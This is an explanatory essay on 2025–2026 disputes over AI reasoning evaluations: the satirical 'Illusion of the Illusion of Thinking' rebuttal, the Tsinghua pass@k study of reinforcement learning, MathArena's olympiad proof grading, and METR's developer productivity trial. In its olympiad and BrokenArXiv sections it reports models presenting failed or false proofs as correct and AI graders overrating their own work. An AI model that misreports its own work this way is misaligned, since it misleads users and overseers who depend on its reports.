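Marcus had in mind Lawsen's rebuttal, "The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking". Its first version, dated 10 June 2025, listed its authors as "C. Opus", of Anthropic, and A. Lawsen, of Open Philanthropy, a US grant-making organisation. C. Opus was Anthropic's model Claude Opus. In a later version, Lawsen explains that Claude had done enough to deserve to be first author but that the preprint server doesn't allow AI authors. He credits himself with the idea, the experiments and the discovery of the key mistake in River Crossing.

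In a blog essay, "When Your Joke Paper Goes Viral", Lawsen wrote that he had meant the comment as obvious satire of people who use language models to write scientific papers, and that he hadn't checked what Claude produced, according to DeepLearning.AI. In a passage quoted by Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, he says a researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly receive papers of about this quality, and he realized that he had "messed up". The Decoder reports that he called going viral "kind of scary". He then corrected the errors but kept his main criticisms, so the comment was no longer just a joke by its second version.

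By then Lawsen's response had circulated widely as a serious refutation. 9to5Mac (2025) called it a "detailed rebuttal" by a researcher. Fudzilla called Lawsen a "top boffin", while Kellogg described him as a non-researcher. Others credited Anthropic. MarkTechPost's *Why Apple's Critique of AI Reasoning Is Premature* (2025) praised "Anthropic's rebuttal", and Arize's *Extra Spicy Morning Paper Review* invited a reading group to discuss a response by "someone at Anthropic". In *Anthropic fires back*, written for the trade publication RCR Wireless, Blackman (2025) described a stand-off between the leader in reasoning models and the laggard, and later had to add a correction.

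AI Central's *The Anthropic Rebuttal* found the comment convincing as an answer to Apple, though not as proof that models reason. The writer added that the response would be even more impressive if Claude had written it, and Claude had written most of it.

If Anthropic had really been the author, readers would have had good reason to be careful, because Apple had tested Anthropic's model and reported that it failed. Anthropic's interest would have been more direct than Apple's, but AI Central's article does not mention it.

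News of the joke gave sceptics an easy way to dismiss the comment. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called it "error-ridden" and the people still sharing it "pathetic". He was right about the errors, but he didn't mention the impossible River Crossing puzzles in this essay or in his seven replies. Lawsen was right about those puzzles, whether or not he was joking. Chan gave a better reason for distrusting the comment. He called it sloppy because it made uncited claims about the mathematical difficulty of the puzzles, at least one of which looked plainly wrong to him.

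Corrections reached some readers late. In November 2025, Hongsup Shin of the Austin ML Journal Club wrote up a discussion of Apple's paper and still credited the comment to Anthropic's researchers. Six days later, after a colleague at Anthropic corrected him, he added a note calling the comment satire and "not genuine research". He kept his own criticisms of Apple's design, which didn't depend on the comment. Blackman had likewise noted that the comment's arguments were the same as before.

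### How many readers checked?

The false credit to Anthropic shows that people didn't look up the authors, but they could still have checked the argument. A mistake about the river-crossing puzzle is better evidence that some didn't. Blackman and AI Central both said the impossible puzzle has six people, when it has six pairs, or twelve people. Six people, or three pairs, can cross even in a two-person boat. Most of the models Apple tested had already collapsed at three pairs, so Blackman and AI Central in effect excused them for failing a puzzle that can be solved.

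Several participants said they hadn't read Apple's paper. One, commenting on Chan's essay, would probably have counted the paper as a small point against language models, but changed his mind after reading Chan's summary. Another, in the web forum thread *About The illusion of thinking*, offered instead a blog post by a language model about the paper and its many replies. Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) quotes the abstract of another paper, "The Illusion of the Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking", which calls Lawsen's joke "a compelling critique".

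Other readers were much more careful. Some found the faulty token calculation in Lawsen's first version, Chan ran the puzzles himself, and Chan's reader searched the appendix for the boat's size. Public posts don't show how many people made checks like these, since someone who checks a paper and finds nothing wrong has little reason to write about it.

People were also still arguing about Apple's study about a year after the release of the models it tested, since the forum thread mentions Claude Opus 4.6, a model from 2026. Another commenter on Chan's essay complained that people cite such studies long after developers have fixed the fault, as with the badly drawn hands in early AI images. Chan agreed that it was silly to pretend that the models of 2025 had the limitations of those from 2020, but added that both sides of any debate make silly claims. Readers can easily apply the findings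 of "The Illusion of Thinking" to newer models by accident, because the title names neither a model nor a date.

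## Whether reasoning training adds new abilities: the Tsinghua study and its critics

While Apple's researchers studied how well reasoning models solve problems, a group at Tsinghua University studied what reasoning training had added to the models.

A base model is a language model that has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into a reasoning model by rewarding answers that a program has checked and found correct, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Many researchers believed that this training teaches models new ways of reasoning, much as it led Go programs to strategies nobody had taught them.

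In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (April 2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues disputed the claim that reasoning training adds new abilities. They reported that the training mostly makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce, and that it can even make the model lose some of them.

### Why there might be a limit

Most of the models in the study learned through a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program gives each correct one a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with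 negative scores less likely.

If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem in 1% of its attempts gets at least one correct answer in only about 8% of groups of eight, and a model that solves it once in a million attempts almost never does. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most call for new reasoning therefore give no signal. A model might still learn something on easier problems that lets it solve harder ones, so this doesn't prove that there is a limit.

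### Counting many attempts

A model may fail on one attempt at a problem it can solve, so Yue and colleagues used pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. Apple used the same measure to compare models with and without reasoning. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and its benchmark score is the average over all the problems.

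Testers don't know p, so they make n attempts, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. Their estimate for the problem is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With four attempts, one of them correct, there are six possible pairs, and three contain only wrong answers. The estimate of pass@2 is therefore 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

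In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first in 2% of its attempts and the second in 1%. The trained model solves the first in 50% of its attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's expected score is 25% and the base model's is 1.5%. The base model takes the lead at 48 attempts per problem. With 256, it has a 99.4% chance of solving the first problem and a 92.4% chance of solving the second, for an average of about 96%, while the trained model's average is still 50%.

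As with Apple's puzzles, though, a model that scores zero may still be able to solve the problem on rare occasions. If the trained model solved the second problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it would still fail all 256 attempts about three times out of four.

### What the Tsinghua group found

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They compared each with a version that another team had trained on GSM8K and a second set of mathematics problems. They also tested two trained models known for strong results on AIME 2024. Across six benchmarks, they sampled 128 answers from each model for most problems and 1,024 for those in some sets, including AIME 2024. They gave both versions of a model the same prompt, without solved examples. They ran similar tests on programming and on mathematics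 problems with pictures.

The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually went ahead. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

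Distillation, which trains a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, gave a different result. A model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k can detect added abilities.

The group also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others and on MATH-500. The table gives the results as percentages.

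| Training steps | 821 problems, 1 attempt | 821 problems, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 450 steps, the trained model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems than the base model at 256 attempts, a drop of about 5 percentage points. After 150 steps, the difference was under a point, and the trained model was slightly ahead on MATH-500. The group also tried five other training methods. All six beat the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts, by at most 1.2 points, and three were also slightly ahead on the 821 problems. Yue and colleagues write that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones across all benchmarks. That is too strong for their own figures, and a safer claim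 is that base models catch up with trained ones and often overtake them.

Other researchers thought highly of the study. Yue received a best-paper award for it at a workshop on AI for mathematics in July 2025. NeurIPS (2025) then named it one of three runners-up for its best-paper awards, and the selection committee called it a "masterfully executed and critically important negative finding".

### Right answers from wrong steps

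A model given a thousand attempts can get the right answer by chance. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one within 1,024 attempts.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both the final answer and the reasoning were correct. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, one of the trained models from the Tsinghua study. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as Yue and colleagues had found. Under the stricter rule, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. AIME 2025 is the better evidence because it was released after the base model's training data cutoff. The advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and another competition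 set, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva.

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model graded each one several times, and the researchers checked some of its grades on the hardest problems. Because the grader was a distilled reasoning model, it may have graded a base model's untidy working more harshly than solutions that resembled its own, though Wen and colleagues give examples of base-model answers with real faults.

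Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the solutions. For each model, they took the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, those it got right in under 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had sound solutions for five of six problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. The AIME samples are too small to settle much.

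One solution that they print as correct shows how hard the judging is. In a town of 900 people, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own a set of golf clubs, 562 own a spade, and all 900 own a bag of sweets. Of these people, 437 own exactly two of the four things and 234 own exactly three. The task is to find how many own all four.

The possessions add up to 2,024. This total counts people with two things one extra time, people with three two extra times and people with all four three extra times. So 2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3X = 900, and X is 73. After some false starts, the base model arrived at this equation, but it added up the possessions to 1,924 instead of 2,024 and the deductions to 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancelled out, and it answered 73. Its method was right but its arithmetic was wrong, so whether the solution passes depends on how strict the reader is.

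The programming results answer the charge of guessing better, because a program can almost never pass a whole set of tests by luck. The models without the extra training still overtook the trained ones. Wen and colleagues tested only mathematics.

Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that rewarding correct answers encourages correct reasoning, assuming that sound reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Solutions with sound reasoning then earn above-average rewards, so training makes them more common. This is compatible with the Tsinghua study, since it explains how training strengthens sound reasoning that a model already produces occasionally, but not how the model first produces it. The assumption can fail, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) concludes that rewarding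 answers alone doesn't ensure that others can check a model's reasoning, or that the answer depends on it.

### Would longer training help?

The models in the Tsinghua study were mostly trained on a single subject. In their 2025 paper on ProRL, NVIDIA's method for prolonged reinforcement learning, Liu and colleagues argued that such experiments may have been too narrow and too short for real exploration. They reported new reasoning patterns after longer training, though Wen and colleagues note that Liu's team also acknowledged some loss on pass@k.

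NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how such training works. The researchers trained a model with only 1.5 billion parameters on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, using some 16,000 hours of processor time. During training, a model's answers tend to become more alike, which leaves it less to learn from. To slow this, the researchers slightly penalised the model for differing from a reference copy of itself, and they occasionally replaced that copy with a newer one so that the model could keep changing.

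The model's average score rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These scores are based on one attempt, so they don't show whether the model could solve problems it previously couldn't solve even with repeated attempts. The model had also started as a distilled model, so the results may not apply to training that starts from a base model.

In the Tsinghua group's own run, by contrast, longer training made pass@256 worse. But that run made about 29 passes through the same 2,000 problems (450 steps of 128 problems each). Repeating a small set may narrow the range of problems a model can solve in a way that more varied training would not, though nobody has shown which difference between the two projects matters most. Even ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and the model then stagnated or got worse, according to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement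 Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*.

The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, another trained model, reported that it solved four AIME 2024 problems that its starting model failed in 64 attempts. In response, the Tsinghua group gave the starting model more attempts and reported on the project page for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that it solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120.

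That is a good reply to anyone who thought 64 failures showed an inability, but the same standard should apply to trained models. If one success in 5,120 attempts shows that a base model has an ability, then 256 or 1,024 failures can't show that a trained model has lost it. The finding that base models catch up still holds, but the claim that training shrinks what a model can do is much weaker.

The group has also been inconsistent about how much it claims. On its project page, it writes of "proving" that the training improves efficiency and not reasoning capacity, but further down it denies claiming that reinforcement learning can never go beyond the base model, and allows that larger models and more data might change the result. In their NeurIPS talk, Yue and colleagues limited the conclusion to current methods in the open-source community. They added a preliminary test of Magistral Medium,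 a stronger model from the French company Mistral, and saw the same pattern. Outsiders can't run this test on the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because those companies don't release the base models.

### The evidence from 2026

More than a year later, the same basic pattern appeared in newer models. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B and ran the base and trained versions 512 times each on 120 AIME problems. Training raised the score on one attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%. At 64 attempts the trained model still led by 51.9% to 43.3%, but at 256 the two were nearly level, with the trained model at 61.4% and the base model at 61.6%. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the base model finished about two problems ahead. These results support the claim that base models catch up more strongly than the claim that they go on to build aclear lead.

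Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of the improvement. They had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's top-ranked next token whenever it differed from the base model's. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement in single-attempt score. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% by itself. Making it write "Wait" at fixed points, as if to check its work, cut its score to less than half. So copying the trained model's habits isn't enough, because where they occur also matters.

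Training may add a lot even though the figure is only 4%, just as a chess player may play far better by taking a grandmaster's advice on one move in 25. At 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the trained model, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trained model's own pass@k doesn't capture the full value of its choices. They also say that no finite number of attempts can reveal every solution a model could produce, so their results don't show that training creates new ones.

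Other work from 2026 is more favourable to the view that training adds new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues that training that follows a curriculum can extend the range of problems a model solves. As evidence, it requires the trained model to solve problems that the base model failed, given the same large number of attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that models gain new abilities by getting better at simple steps and combining them.

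The arithmetic makes this plausible. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time. It would complete all 20 about once in a million attempts, so no realistic pass@k test would register a success. If practice on shorter problems raised its accuracy to 95% per step, it would solve the long problem 36% of the time.

### What counts as new?

Whether that model has gained an ability depends partly on how "ability" is defined. Before training, it could already do each of the 20 steps and, very rarely, solve the whole problem. Yet anyone who used the trained model would say that it had learned to solve the problem. The Tsinghua group accepts that rarity matters. It writes on its project page that reinforcement learning might find a solution that the base model has a one in 10,000 or 100,000 chance of producing, but is extremely unlikely to find one with a chance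 of one in ten billion. An ability could therefore count as new if the base model's chance was low enough, but the group names no threshold.

Researchers disagree less about the measurements. Wen and colleagues reproduced the ordinary pass@k result before proposing a stricter measure, and Zhang and colleagues found much the same in newer models. An online reading list, *awesome RLVR boundary*, sorts papers on the question into "Skepticism" and "Optimism". Its maintainers ask people who submit optimistic papers for pass@k evidence, usually with at least 128 attempts, and no longer consider better single-attempt scores relevant. Both camps know what evidence would count against them. The open questions are mostly whether other kinds of training can do more and whether a correct answer with faulty steps should count.

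The dispute matters little to many users. Someone who asks a question once gets a better answer from the trained model, and the Tsinghua group agrees that the training is useful. Hundreds of attempts help only if something can pick out the correct one, as tests can for a computer program. The dispute matters more to people who expect reinforcement learning to carry models far beyond what they learned from human text.

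None of the main replies to the Tsinghua study uses the group's affiliation as an argument against it. The group answers seven questions on its project page about its methods, its claims and how it differs from earlier work, but none about motives. Wen and colleagues, several of them at Microsoft, call the group's hypothesis "adventurous" but criticise only the measure and the inference. Critics on the other side don't seem to have pointed out that NVIDIA sells the chips that long training runs need. The NeurIPS award committee even included people from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which all build AI models.

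People argued about Apple's motives for its puzzle study but not about the Tsinghua group's motives, and any of three differences could explain why. The Tsinghua group had no rival product to protect. It mostly tested open models, so critics could repeat the work instead of speculating about it. Apple's study also reached a much wider audience. Researchers seldom question each other's motives in papers, so the lack of such criticism there is weak evidence of what readers thought in private.

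## A test of olympiad proofs and how quickly its result aged

The argument over the Tsinghua study was partly about whether a correct answer with faulty steps should count. Such an answer counts for very little at a mathematical olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. For *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release in March 2025 and had experts mark the proofs. Every model in the first round of grading earned less than 5% of the points. At the next year's USAMO, the best models earned more than 95%.

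### Right answers without proofs

The researchers work at ETH Zurich and at INSAIT, an institute at Sofia University. Their group also runs MathArena, a website that tests models on newly held mathematics contests, most of which check only the final answer. Models did very well on these. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) reported in *MathArena* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.5% on the 2025 AIME and DeepSeek's R1 scored 70%, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants. The AIME is a qualifying round for the USAMO, so readers could easily have taken these scores as a sign that the models were ready for the USAMO.

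Problem 5 of the 2025 USAMO shows that finding a correct answer can be much easier than proving it. The problem asks for which whole numbers k the kth powers of the entries in any row of Pascal's triangle add up to a multiple of the number of entries. The row 1, 2, 1 has three entries, and the sums for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 6, 10 and 18. Only the second and fourth are divisible by 3, so a solver might guess within a minute that the answer is "all even k". That is correct, and a contest that checked only answers would give it full marks. The hard part is to prove that even powers work in every row, and no model in the study's main table averaged more than 0.2 points out of 7 on this problem.

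Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that USAMO problems are also harder than AIME problems, so the need for a proof doesn't explain the whole gap between the two scores.

### Marking the proofs

The four graders had each been on their country's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or had reached the final stage of selection for it. Two of them independently marked each problem. The USAMO publishes no official marking scheme, so the graders wrote their own, with up to seven points per problem and credit for partial progress. For Problem 1, a solution earned one point for a formula for each digit of a number, three for rearranging it into a usable form, two for showing that the digits are large enough, and one for finishing the argument.

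Each model tried every problem four times. The table gives the average totals out of 42, along with the scores two AI models gave when they marked the same proofs.

| Model | o3-mini as grader | Claude 3.7 Sonnet as grader | Human graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6 | 19.3 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 19.3 | 14.9 | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 10.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
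| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 18.4 | 1.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 23.8 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 19.3 | 21.0 | 1.2 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 17.1 | 0.9 |

The team added Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 after the first round. Gemini earned almost all its points on two of the six problems. The seven other models produced nearly 175 solutions between them, and only one, by Grok 3, got full marks.

Most of the mistakes were gaps in logic. On Problem 2, Claude needed to find a polynomial with no zero coefficients. It showed that two candidates couldn't both have a zero coefficient in the same position, then concluded that one of them had no zero coefficients at all. That doesn't follow, because the first could have a zero coefficient in one position and the second in another.

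Another kind of mistake seems to come from reasoning training, in which models learn to put a final answer in a box. On Problem 5, Alibaba's QwQ correctly found that all even numbers satisfy the condition, but then reasoned that it had to give a single number and answered 2.

The models always presented their failed proofs as correct, whereas people who fail an olympiad problem usually know it. This part of the result matters most to anyone who might use a model for mathematics, because it takes an expert to detect a confident wrong proof, and o3-mini gave its own failed proofs almost half marks.

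### What was left to object to

The design ruled out several complaints critics had made about other studies. The problems were new, so models could hardly have memorised them. People marked the proofs, and the team published the solutions, marking schemes and graders' notes so that anyone could check a mark they thought unfair. The team also told the models in the prompt that human judges would grade the proof and that they would lose points for skipping steps.

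These safeguards were weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3, whose solutions were not fully anonymous to the graders. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the MathArena group writes that the best model released before the contest scored just below 5%, which implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro was released afterwards. But Balunović and colleagues argue that a few days is too little time for a developer to train a model on new problems.

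A reader could suspect that the marking was too strict, though critics seem to have published little about it. The same group later gave some models nearly full marks. Official graders at the December 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates also gave 86% to proofs that the group submitted from a DeepSeek model, which worked in a harness built for proofs. These results don't confirm that the March 2025 marks were right, but they make it unlikely that general hostility from the graders explains them.

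The harness leaves more room for doubt. In March, each attempt was a single answer. When the group tested models on the 2025 IMO, it let each model write 32 proofs per problem and pick the best by judging them in a knockout tournament. The best model scored 38% this way, and a grader who looked at some of the raw proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without the selection step. A similar step might have raised the March scores, but only for models that can recognize a good proof, and o3-mini's marking suggests that it couldn't.

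The result also depended on which models were tested, because the field was changing so quickly. A later version of the paper covers 11 models, including OpenAI's newer o3 and o4-mini, and the best averaged about 30%. The test also had only six problems, and the researchers say they can't reliably separate models with similar scores. This limitation hardly affects the main finding, since almost every model scored close to zero.

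### Gold medals in July 2025

The IMO took place four months after the USAMO. None of the publicly available models that the MathArena group tested on it reached the bronze threshold of 19 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.3, and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, averaged 16.

OpenAI and Google, however, announced that their experimental models had each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. According to Reuters' *Google clinches milestone gold at global math competition* (2025), no AI system had reached that threshold before.

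Google entered officially and IMO judges certified its result, while OpenAI evaluated its own model on the problems, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). GDN Online reported that OpenAI published first, on the Saturday, and told reporters that an IMO board member had allowed it to publish once the closing ceremony was over. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a post quoted by Willison that his company had waited at the IMO's request and had received "the first official gold-level performance grading for an AI system".

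OpenAI's result still looks sound. The research institute Epoch AI examined both companies' proofs, and its *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that both models solved five problems in a single submission without a logical gap. The result was less impressive as a sign of new ability, because the five problems were easy to medium by IMO standards, according to ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, and earlier models had already solved problems of that kind. The sixth problem was one of the three hardest since 2000, and no model even found the right answer.

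In the same month, public models were still failing by the March study's standards while unreleased ones were winning gold. Someone who judged "current models" by the ones they could use would have reached a different conclusion from someone inside either company.

### The contests of 2026

In March 2026 the group tested a new generation of models on that year's USAMO. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 47.0%. GPT-5.5, released the month after the contest, scored 98.2%.

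This time three AI models marked the proofs first, and people then reviewed all the grades. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that the reviewers changed very little, but they may have been influenced by the marks they saw, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent gradings would be. GPT-5.4 marked its own proofs, but the Gemini and Claude markers gave them about the same score. AI marking had improved enormously since o3-mini's attempt, but a single model's marks for its own work were still unreliable. Gemini and Claude both scored their own proofs too highly, with Claude giving its proofs 58.9%, nearly 12 points more than the final mark.

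The IMO followed in Shanghai in July. The Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a perfect score, according to HotNews.ro's *Premieră* (2026), carrying an AFP report. Only seven of the 666 human contestants matched that. Xiaohongshu said it had sent its solutions to the organisers for marking and that the rules forbade human help. In this report, the official status of the two companies' results rests on their own announcements, whereas the human results come from the IMO's ranking.

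Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, also claimed perfect scores for four other models, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) points out that AI agents based on Claude marked these models' proofs in a test Das organised himself, and that much of the press treated all six results as equivalent. The four models may well deserve their scores. Someone with olympiad experience should still check the proofs before anyone puts these results beside officially marked ones, because the 2025 study showed that AI graders can badly overrate a proof, and even the much better graders of 2026 favoured their own work.

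### Did capability proponents accept the March result?

Epoch AI wrote in August 2025 that "no model did well at first" on the USAMO, accepting the March scores but not the pessimistic reading of them. The writer recalled arguing at the time that models like o3-mini already had much of what they needed and that minor improvements would probably be enough. Later results support that forecast better than they support the study's broader suggestion that existing training methods might not be enough.

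Epoch AI measures AI progress and doesn't sell models, so it doesn't represent capability proponents in general. The developers' behaviour is better evidence of how proponents received the test. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think, an enhanced version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, had solved one of the harder problems from the same USAMO. Google would have had little reason to advertise this if it thought the test worthless. The MathArena group also lists Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and DeepSeek among the developers that have used its tests in reports on their models.

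This shows that developers found the tests useful, which isn't the same as accepting what the researchers concluded in March. No developer seems to have rejected the scores publicly, though a company whose next model is about to do much better may see no point in arguing. Some developers adopted the test, but there is too little evidence to say that proponents as a group accepted the finding.

Repeated testing probably helped the group's credibility, mainly because its results favoured different sides. Its researchers say that in February 2025, a month before the USAMO, they were the first to show that reasoning models' high scores on old contests carried over to new ones. They then published very low scores for proofs, and later near-perfect ones. A group determined to make AI look weak would not have published the favourable results. The group also tries to reproduce a developer's own figures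 before it publishes different ones, which helps it avoid mistaking a badly configured test for a weak model.

The group could still be making the same error every year. It also changed its method between contests, from single answers to the best of 32 and then to AI-assisted marking, so its scores aren't strictly comparable. Google Cloud supplied computing resources for MathArena, but there is no sign that this affected the marking, and Google's best model earned only a quarter of the points in the March study.

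### Refuted or overtaken?

A finding is overtaken, rather than refuted, if it was right about the models tested but newer models do better. Refuting it means showing that it was wrong when it came out. GPT-5.4's score of 95.2% therefore can't refute the claim that o3-mini scored 0.9 out of 42 in 2025. To do that, someone would have to show that the graders had missed correct proofs, or run the old models again under the same conditions and get much higher scores. The informal rerun of Apple's distractor test was an attempt to refute the original result, because it included the old version of GPT-4o.

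Later results overtook most of the March result. The doubtful case is Gemini 2.5 Pro. A UCLA professor claimed that it produced gold-level work on the 2025 IMO with a better harness and no further training, but Epoch AI notes that nobody had independently verified this. If the claim is true, the March score remains correct for single attempts, but the wider conclusion that such models were "inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning tasks" was already too strong for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

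People still quoted Apple's papers after newer models had replaced the ones tested, and they could do the same with this paper. But the full title of *Proof or Bluff?* includes the year of the olympiad, 2025, so readers can at least see how old the result is.

Models now score higher on olympiad proofs, but they still often claim success when they have failed. For its BrokenArXiv test, the MathArena group altered results from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it said that the statement was false or that it couldn't find a proof. GPT-5.5 passed 71.7% of the time, compared with 37.7% for GPT-5.4 and 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison with 2025 is rough, because these questions are harder than olympiad problems and the request itself is misleading. But a model that had just written nearly perfect olympiad proofs still claimed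 to prove most of the false statements.

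## METR's trial of AI tools in software work and later field tests

An olympiad test measures what a model can do alone. People who use AI at work have to explain the task, wait for the answer, check it and fix it, so a model can do well on tests and still save them little time.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested how AI tools affect the speed of real programming work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

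### A coin toss for every task

The developers had contributed to their open-source projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour. Each developer listed real jobs, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the developer could use AI.

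Developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, on tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, and had to work without generative AI on the rest. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

METR randomised tasks instead of people because 16 people are too few to split into two comparable groups, and one very fast programmer could have skewed the result. Each developer did some tasks with AI allowed and others without it, so differences in skill largely cancelled out. Fixing the tasks in advance also avoided a problem with studies that count lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise those counts by making code wordier or by leading people to split one job into several.

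Random assignment can still produce uneven groups. Tasks done with AI took 34% longer on average, but the developers' own forecasts suggest these tasks were also slightly harder. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this, which reduced the estimated slowdown to 19%. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, so the true slowdown could be barely noticeable or twice the estimate. The finding that people expected too much from AI is much more certain. The developers' forecast of a 24% time saving lies far outside the interval, as do the forecasts of the 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists METR asked, who predicted average savings of 38% and 39% respectively.

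### What could have distorted the measurement

The trial's 246 tasks came from only 16 developers. Tasks by the same developer resemble one another, so they contain less information than tasks from 246 different developers would. This makes the estimate imprecise but doesn't bias it towards a slowdown.

The developers also reported their own working times. Since they believed AI was saving them time, any bias would probably have led them to report too little time with AI, which would hide a slowdown. METR labelled 128 screen recordings in detail and kept the 74 that passed its checks, including a check that the recording roughly matched the reported time. It used those 74 only to analyse how developers spent their time, and calculated the 19% slowdown from all 246 tasks.

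In the recordings, developers with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the AI, reviewing its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to AI code.

Some developers said they used AI more than usual because they were in an experiment. This overuse could have slowed them down even if AI helps in normal use, but the slowdown was similar for developers who said they had used it normally.

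A harder problem is that AI may have led the developers to do more work. On tasks with AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected the task to take. If some of that was extra documentation or testing, part of the extra time went into improving the result. Becker and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. Developers who said their tasks had grown were slowed down less than the others, but they should have been slowed down more if extra work explained the slowdown.

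METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown. It found evidence for five and against six, and couldn't tell for the other ten. It also warned that the trial was too small for firm conclusions about subgroups, so its answers to these objections are less certain than its main result.

### Whom the result applies to

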